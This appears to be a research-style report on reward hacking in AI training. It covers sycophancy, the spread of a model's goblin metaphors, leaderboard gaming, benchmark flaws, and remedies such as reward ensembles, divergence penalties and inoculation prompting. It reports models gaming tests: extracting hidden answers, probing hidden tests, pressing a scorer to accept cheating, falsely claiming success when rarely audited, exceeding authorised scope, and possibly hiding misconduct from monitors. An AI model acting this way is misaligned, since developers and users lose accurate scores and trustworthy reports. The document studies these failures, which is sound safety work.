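OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even when trials with users look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people soon tire of. But long-term satisfaction is also a proxy,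 because someone may stay happy for years with bad advice, as a client may with a false tax return that nobody checks.

The sycophancy is well established, and outside accounts such as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describe it. Its cause is less certain, because OpenAI alone could inspect the reward signals and said only that each change "may have played a part". To measure how much the thumbs signal contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model again with every change except that one.

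### Goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time, but the habit grew with later models.

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per answer with the Nerdy personality as without it.

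The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared models' answers to the same task, some of which mentioned goblins or gremlins and some of which didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

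Training applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as the habit grew under those instructions, it grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks later training may have spread it further by reusing some of the models' own answers as examples to imitate. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

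OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

The investigation produced better evidence of a cause than OpenAI had for GPT-4o, because it compared answers to the same task and tracked the habit through training. Training a second copy of the model without the reward would be a stricter test. The investigation was unusually easy because anyone can count the word "goblin". No single word identifies flattery or false confidence, so a similar rise in either could take longer to notice and trace.

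### Models ranked by votes

User votes also determine the rankings on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's comparison website, where users do not know which models they are judging. LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, as Simon Willison recorded on his blog. The downloadable version was a different model. According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 contests, in which the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. AiNews reports that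 the public version later ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta had also included the word "Experimental" in the model's name. The votes don't show that the customised version gave worse answers, since people may have good reasons to prefer a chattier model. But its rating was a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to download the public version.

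*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had tested 10 between January and March. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the highest rating is using best-of-n sampling on whole models, so the published rating tends to overstate the model's true rating, an effect known as the winner's curse.

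To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a gap of this size is within the margin of error, about 20 points either way. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the ratings of identical models differ only by chance and a company that publishes the higher one benefits from that chance.

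The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but gave conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

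A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for chance errors. If a model wins half of 3,000 votes, the standard error of its share is $\sqrt{0.25/3000}$, or 0.9 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 6 rating points. The highest of 50 such ratings will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. This excess shrinks as new votes come in, because the luck that put the model first doesn't affect the new votes.

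New votes will not correct a fault that voters like. If a variant wins because its answers are longer and more decorated, new voters will probably prefer it too, and its rating will stay high. LMArena argues that any larger boost must come from real improvements and that helping companies find their best model is good, but "best" here means most popular with voters.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. Improvement mainly on one kind of test suggests that the model has learned to suit that test. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

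Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its main product. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every result and limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. LMArena said any company could test several variants. It agreed to mark a model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

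### Tests without human judges

Automatic tests produce scores that don't depend on voters' preferences. But a model can still find a way to pass without doing the task, as a boat-racing agent did when it collected points without finishing the race.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

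| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | Over 270 | Not given |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester drops those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above the 50% that defines the time horizon.

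METR normally treats cheating as failure, but this can underestimate a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. It can also overestimate a model if some cheating goes undetected, because the test then records a success. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of Sol's abilities. Based on other test results and the general trend, it believed that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

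METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and Redwood Research found the agents had spent days trying to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheating.

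Automatic tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a description of a real software bug and runs hidden tests on its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

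About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the record of 80.9% at the time. Some models passed problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these, and in one case its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the required name of a setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. Near the top of the range, a higher score could therefore mean that a model had memorized more of the test.

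OpenAI audited only problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. An audit of frequent failures is also likely to find tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient, because a lenient test lets faulty code pass.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. In 9.4% of all tasks, the fault human reviewers cited most often was insufficient checking, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's AI-assisted review.

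The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the test. This doesn't prove that it cheated, because a correct fix can also pass an incomplete test. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

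These audits show that an automatic score can be wrong in either direction, but most of the faults they describe are not reward hacking. A model that fails a test because it chose a different function name has not gamed anything. But if a developer used the same tests as a reward, training would favour guessing the expected name over writing an equally good fix with a different name.

### Rates in system cards

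Some developers measure how often their models cheat by giving them coding tasks that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking* by hugobowne summarises results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and All Things How gives figures for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Cheated with no special instruction | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
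| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The instruction made the biggest difference for Opus 4.7, which, without it, cheated as often as Opus 4.6 did. Such instructions do not always reduce cheating. On a separate set of impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time with a neutral prompt and 31.6% with one that discouraged cheating.

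All six percentages in the table are multiples of 2.5, which is what 40 attempts per figure would produce. If there were 40, then 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts, and chance could easily explain the gap. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because a model that cannot succeed honestly must either fail or cheat, whereas most users' tasks have a real solution. METR adds that cheating rates can depend on the instructions and the exact wording of the task.

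The figures published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, measure broader misconduct than reward hacking. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, its monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. The Next Web (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's account, Astra never tried to exceed its authorised scope in testing, compared with 48% for Sol without safeguards. Reward hacking can occur without either kind of misconduct, as when a model pads its answers to please a rater but stays within its authorised scope.

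A lower rate of observed misconduct can mean that a model behaves better or that testers catch it less often. OpenAI's system card for Astra acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the evaluations can show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. METR had raised this concern when it tested Sol. Sol's misconduct was fairly open, which METR found reassuring in one respect because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said that if later models showed much less misconduct, it might worry more that they had learned to avoid detection.

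To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to know what training rewarded. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed investigating whether particular training runs reinforced a model's misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would also require access to records that developers currently control.

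## Trials of remedies

OpenAI dealt with its models' goblins by finding the reward signal that favoured them and removing it. This works when a developer can identify the fault. Researchers have also tested remedies for faults that nobody has found yet. Some change the reward or how training optimises it, while others change the judge or what a model learns when it finds an exploit.

### Several reward models instead of one

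An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If they make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will stand out because the others disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$. The first takes their average $\bar r$. The second, worst-case optimisation, takes the lowest. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

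$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

This table applies all three to invented scores, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Bad, one model overrates it | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Bad, all models overrate it | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

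The average prefers the second answer to the good one, while the two cautious rules reject it. None of them rejects the third answer.

The waitress's tax returns show the same thing. Suppose she visits three of GAO's ten preparers and files the return with the lowest refund instead of the highest. Averaged over the 120 possible sets of three, her refund is overstated by about $204, compared with $1,374 for a single preparer and $2,819 for the highest of three. But seven of the ten preparers left out her tips, and if she visited three of those seven, even the lowest refund would be at least $654 too high.

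Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. In one version they reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than a single proxy's with exact labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in up to 12,500 draws, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

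In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensemble rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it until a KL penalty of 0.01 was added, which did not noticeably lower performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance considerably. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty did no more than early stopping, so a small penalty may be more useful with an ensemble than by itself.

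The random label errors probably make the method look more effective than it is. Randomly reversed labels reflect no consistent preference, so different reward models are likely to fit them differently. But if raters consistently favour long answers, every model trained on their choices can learn to do the same.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, again changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining were used to pick the best of the same 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

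Before combining such models, the researchers had to give their scores a common zero point. Comparisons do not set one, and without it the lowest of several scores would be meaningless. They added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

In summarisation, policies trained with the largest single reward models had a win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Ensembles whose members shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons judged the summaries, and it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as judge, they found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

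Even the most varied ensembles failed to prevent some habits. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members' scores tend to differ on close calls, but the members can all extend the same mistaken pattern to answers far from their training data.

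Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that need less, such as giving one shared model several scoring heads or averaging the weights of several reward models. Because these methods share most of the model, they probably lose some of the variety that made separately pretrained ensembles work better.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

An ensemble measures disagreement among models, but the people who supply the ratings may disagree too. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines both kinds of disagreement. Let $\mu$ be the average estimated value of an action, $\sigma_m$ the standard deviation across models and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation across human ratings. The agent chooses the action with the highest

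$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

where $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind of uncertainty counts. An action worth 12 with a denominator of 2 gets a score of 6, and loses to an action worth 10 that everyone agrees about.

Singha tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent can walk to a goal worth 10 points or collect 4 points at a time from traps that represent a misleading reward. Three simulated annotators supplied noisy ratings. On the largest grid, discounting cut trap visits in the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. Another table in the paper gives 141 and 10 visits for the same grid size and number of episodes. The counts differ widely between the tables, but the percentage reduction is similar.

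The agent that avoided the traps earned an average of only 1.23 points per episode, which Singha attributes to that avoidance. But reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so unless other deductions made up the difference, the agent must often have failed to reach it. Avoiding the traps doesn't show that the agent learned the task, since an agent that stands still avoids them too.

The formula would need to change for RLHF. Singha's guarantees assume that values are not negative, but a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so an uncertain action worth −6 with a denominator of 2 would score −3 and beat a certain one worth −4. The method also assumes that large errors come with large uncertainty. If raters and models all overrate confident answers, the method would detect no uncertainty and would not lower those answers'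 scores.

### Penalties on distance from a starting policy

A developer can limit how far training optimizes the reward instead of correcting the reward itself. The usual KL penalty can stay small even when a rare answer has an enormous error, so Laidlaw and colleagues proposed using chi-squared divergence. A standard RLHF penalty compares the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to each action in a given situation. Theirs can instead compare the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches a situation and takes each action there.

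Penalising changes in occupancy measures rather than in individual actions matters when the effects of actions accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward favoured spending less on insulin. A policy could give only slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each step, yet leave the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures increases when glucose levels become unusual, even if each action looks similar.

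The next table gives median true rewards from five runs of each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
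| Proxy, chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, only the occupancy penalties improved on the starting policy, and they achieved most of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, all the methods fell far short of training on the true reward.

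For chatbots, chi-squared divergence beat KL by only 0.13 points, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. A chatbot's answer to a single prompt counts as one action, so comparing occupancy is equivalent to comparing actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more for models that hold long conversations or use tools. They could not include a policy trained on the true RLHF reward because that reward, a larger reward model, could itself be hacked.

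The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers picked by looking at the true reward. Developers use a proxy because they can't see the true reward, so they couldn't pick the strength this way.

### Training against the worst plausible goal

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the goal under the starting policy. Many different goals have the same correlation with a given score, so the method trains the policy to do as well as possible on whichever of those goals it serves worst.

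To see how this works, put the score and the true value on scales where each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy. Call them $u$ and $v$. If their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$v = \rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z$$

where $z$ is everything about the true value that the score does not track. It also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with $u$. The developer knows nothing else about it.

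Let $g$ be the average of $u$ under the new policy, which is the number of standard deviations by which training has raised the score. The average true value is then $\rho g$ plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the new average of $z$. We still need to find how low that average of $z$ could be.

For each output, let $w$ be its new probability divided by its old one. The new average of $z$ equals the average of $(w-1)z$ under the starting policy, and the average of $(w-1)^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. Part of $w-1$ rises and falls with $u$. That part accounts for $g^2$ of the divergence and cannot affect the average of $z$, because $z$ and $u$ are uncorrelated. The rest has a mean square of $\chi^2 - g^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the average of a product can be, the average of $z$ cannot fall below $-\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. The training objective is therefore

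$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \rho\,g \;-\; \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The first term rewards a higher score, and the second penalises only the movement that a higher score does not account for. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee is looser because it penalises the whole divergence. This table compares the two guarantees when the correlation is 0.8 and the score has risen by one standard deviation.

| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in the goal, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed change in the goal, worst case |
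|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The new guarantee is much better than the old one only when nearly all of the change in the policy has gone into raising the score. Once the policy has changed in many other ways, the two guarantees are almost the same.

In practice nobody can compute $w$ exactly, so the training program estimates it in each round. The program samples from the current policy, trains a classifier to distinguish those samples from the starting policy's, and estimates $w$ from the classifier's confidence. It then uses the estimate to calculate the objective and updates the policy. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained this classifier too briefly, so the policy still entered situations that the starting policy never reached. Training the classifier longer also improved the older method.

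The new method achieved better worst-case results than the older one across the test environments. This advantage is partly expected, because the new method trained on the quantity used for the comparison. A fairer test used 1,000 possible goals at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new policies had a higher average and varied less over a wide range of correlations. On the RLHF task, Liu and colleagues tried an ensemble of reward models, which improved the true score only slightly over the starting policy.

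A developer still has to choose $\rho$ without seeing the goal. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. Their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee does not hold. The method also treats anything the starting policy never does as potentially disastrous, so it would avoid a new and better kind of answer along with the bad ones.

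A second version of the method limits this pessimism by assuming that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and journey time. It identifies the weights that would hurt the policy most, which could help a developer repair the proxy. Its advantage shrank when the researchers tested it on goals that included features missing from training.

### Avoiding steep peaks in the score

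A small change to an answer usually makes a small difference to its quality. If a change in formatting doubles the score, the reward model has probably made a mistake. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this idea to steer training away from places where the score climbs steeply. If $J(\phi)$ is the average score of a policy with parameters $\phi$, their objective is

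$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how fast the score changes as the parameters change, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, steep or gentle, so the penalty acts earlier, by discouraging training from starting up a steep slope.

The program estimates the penalty's effect by calculating the gradient, moving the parameters a tiny distance along it and calculating the gradient again. In one experiment, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but the whole step became only about 1% slower because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

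Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions. The table gives each model's win rate against a set of reference answers.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RLHF, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RLHF, KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| RLHF, gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

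GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for training and judged the results. As with a gold model, the test misses that judge's own mistakes.

The researchers also tried periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy. On Reddit summaries scored by a gold model, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, though a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve. In theory, the best policy after several resets is the same as with a weaker fixed penalty, but weakening the penalty did not work as well in practice. The researchers think this is because training reaches gentler slopes before each reset.

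The gradient also grew as reward hacking began in one set of runs, so a developer might use that growth as a warning. But it would miss reward errors with a gentle slope. For example, a policy can drift towards padding if each extra sentence adds a little to the score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could even favour such errors. Their theory also assumes that true quality changes smoothly, but a single mistake can ruin a piece of work, such as a wrong digit in a calculation or a child wrongly claimed on a tax return.

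### Changing the judge

A grader using a written rubric marks each criterion separately and adds up the points. The developer can then see which criteria produced a high score, whereas a simple choice between two answers does not record the grader's reasons.

Adding up criteria creates a problem if some are easier to meet than others. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format, in effect a two-item rubric. A gradient penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2% but made its formatting slightly worse. They conclude that training without the penalty had overemphasized format, the easier criterion.

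They also say that training without the penalty concentrated on easy questions in a harder set of problems, but the evidence for this is weaker. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points on the easiest group and fell on the other four. That looks more like a general decline than a policy gaining reward from easy questions.

A rubric can also omit something important. Suppose a rubric for tax returns gives points for listing every wage form, explaining each deduction and getting the arithmetic right. A preparer who leaves out a waitress's cash tips loses no points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used several strong models to grade each criterion for its reference score. Doing the same here would catch some grading errors but would not add a criterion for unreported income.

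An AI judge can apply a rubric cheaply, but a policy can learn to fool it. Ackermann and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter judge the problem, the correct answer and the policy's reasoning, and asked it to score correctness from 1 to 5. They compared this judge with a program that checked only the final answer. The figures show accuracy on new problems.

| Training | Smaller policy, program | Smaller policy, AI judge | Larger policy, program | Larger policy, AI judge |
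|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, training against the judge left the larger policy almost unable to solve problems, even though the judge had the answer key. The policies had found odd formatting that caused the judge to make grading errors. Both penalties helped, but the program was still a better source of reward than the judge. The judge was small by current standards, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found that larger judges were harder to fool. A program can replace the judge only where a correct answer has a predictable form.

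Checking each step of the work, as well as the result, should catch an answer that is right by luck, but this depends on how the grader combines the step scores. If the grader uses the percentage of steps that pass, a solution with one wrong step out of five scores 80%. Adding 15 trivial but true steps raises the score to 95% without improving the solution. Scoring a solution by its worst step removes the incentive to add such steps. The model can still gain by hiding the mistake in a step that is hard for the grader to check, or by doing the important work where the grader cannot see it.

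AI help for human raters is meant to catch mistakes that people would miss for lack of time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people given three minutes accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers from a trained model. An assistant that pointed to a real error in 80% of the wrong answers would reduce that to 13%, if people always acted on its help and their misses were unrelated to the assistant's. The figure would be 20% if every wrong answer the assistant missed also fooled the people.

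Neither figure would hold if the developer then trained a policy on the assisted judgements, because training would favour wrong answers that got past both the assistant and the people. The assistant also needs a reward, and if it is rewarded for persuading people that an answer is wrong, it could learn to invent faults.

People and AI reviewers may also notice different things, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. That is a reason to keep some human review that does not start from an AI system's findings.

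### What a model learns from an exploit

When a judge misses an exploit, it rewards the model for using it, and what the model learns may carry over to other tasks. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study that Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. They built four training environments with deliberate loopholes and used reinforcement learning to train several kinds of language model in them, without telling the models to cheat.

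In one environment, models learned to refuse harmful requests written in the style of a safety test but to comply with those written in other styles. In another, they learned to increase word overlap in their summaries at the expense of sense. A third environment let them tamper with the record of their own score. In the fourth, models graded their own answers, and when audits were rare, they learned to claim success whether or not they had succeeded.

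Simple arithmetic explains the effect of rare audits. Suppose a model that has failed earns nothing for admitting it, 1 point for a false claim that nobody audits, and a penalty of $c$ points for one that an auditor catches. With an audit rate of $p$, lying pays on average if

$$(1-p) - pc > 0$$

With a penalty of 4 points, lying raises the expected score whenever auditors check less than 20% of claims. At an audit rate of 1%, roughly the highest that US taxpayers face in a year, the penalty would have to be 99 points to remove the incentive to lie.

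Chen's team found that the exploits carried over to new tasks and helped models discover other exploits sooner. A second model trained on the output of one that cheated also cheated more. IBM Research's summary gives no rates, so the size of these effects is unclear. The summary also calls the problem broader than reward hacking because it can arise when the reward is correctly designed. That claim is doubtful for the self-grading task, where the model earned reward for claiming success, which is a proxy for success.

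The team recommends using training data without hidden shortcuts and testing models under varied conditions. Both would help with faults developers can anticipate. Models in the study often improved at the real task while they learned to cheat, so rising performance would not alert developers to the faults they can't anticipate.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) studied models that learned to exploit coding environments. The models went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding tests, but they did so less when the training instructions permitted the exploit.

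This remedy, known as inoculation prompting, leaves the reward unchanged. It probably works because the instruction changes what the model learns from being rewarded for the exploit. A model rewarded for gaming a test against instructions may learn to break other rules, but if the instructions permit the exploit, the model is following them when it earns the reward. The IRS's warning letters to tax preparers also left the reward for large refunds in place, but they told preparers to stop. Inoculation prompting permits the exploit, so it does not improve the model's work on the task.

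The improvement may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which cites Anthropic's study, argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. A model might behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles its training. A February 2026 post by Maxime Riché and nielsrolf raises a related objection to inoculation experiments. If a model learns a habit only under a particular instruction, the habit may fade without that instruction because the prompt looks different, regardless of what the instruction said.

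Researchers could separate these explanations by training one group of models with permission to use the exploit and another with an unrelated instruction of the same length. They would then have to test both groups on prompts that resemble training and on ordinary ones. In OpenAI's models, references to goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which is a reason to test widely.
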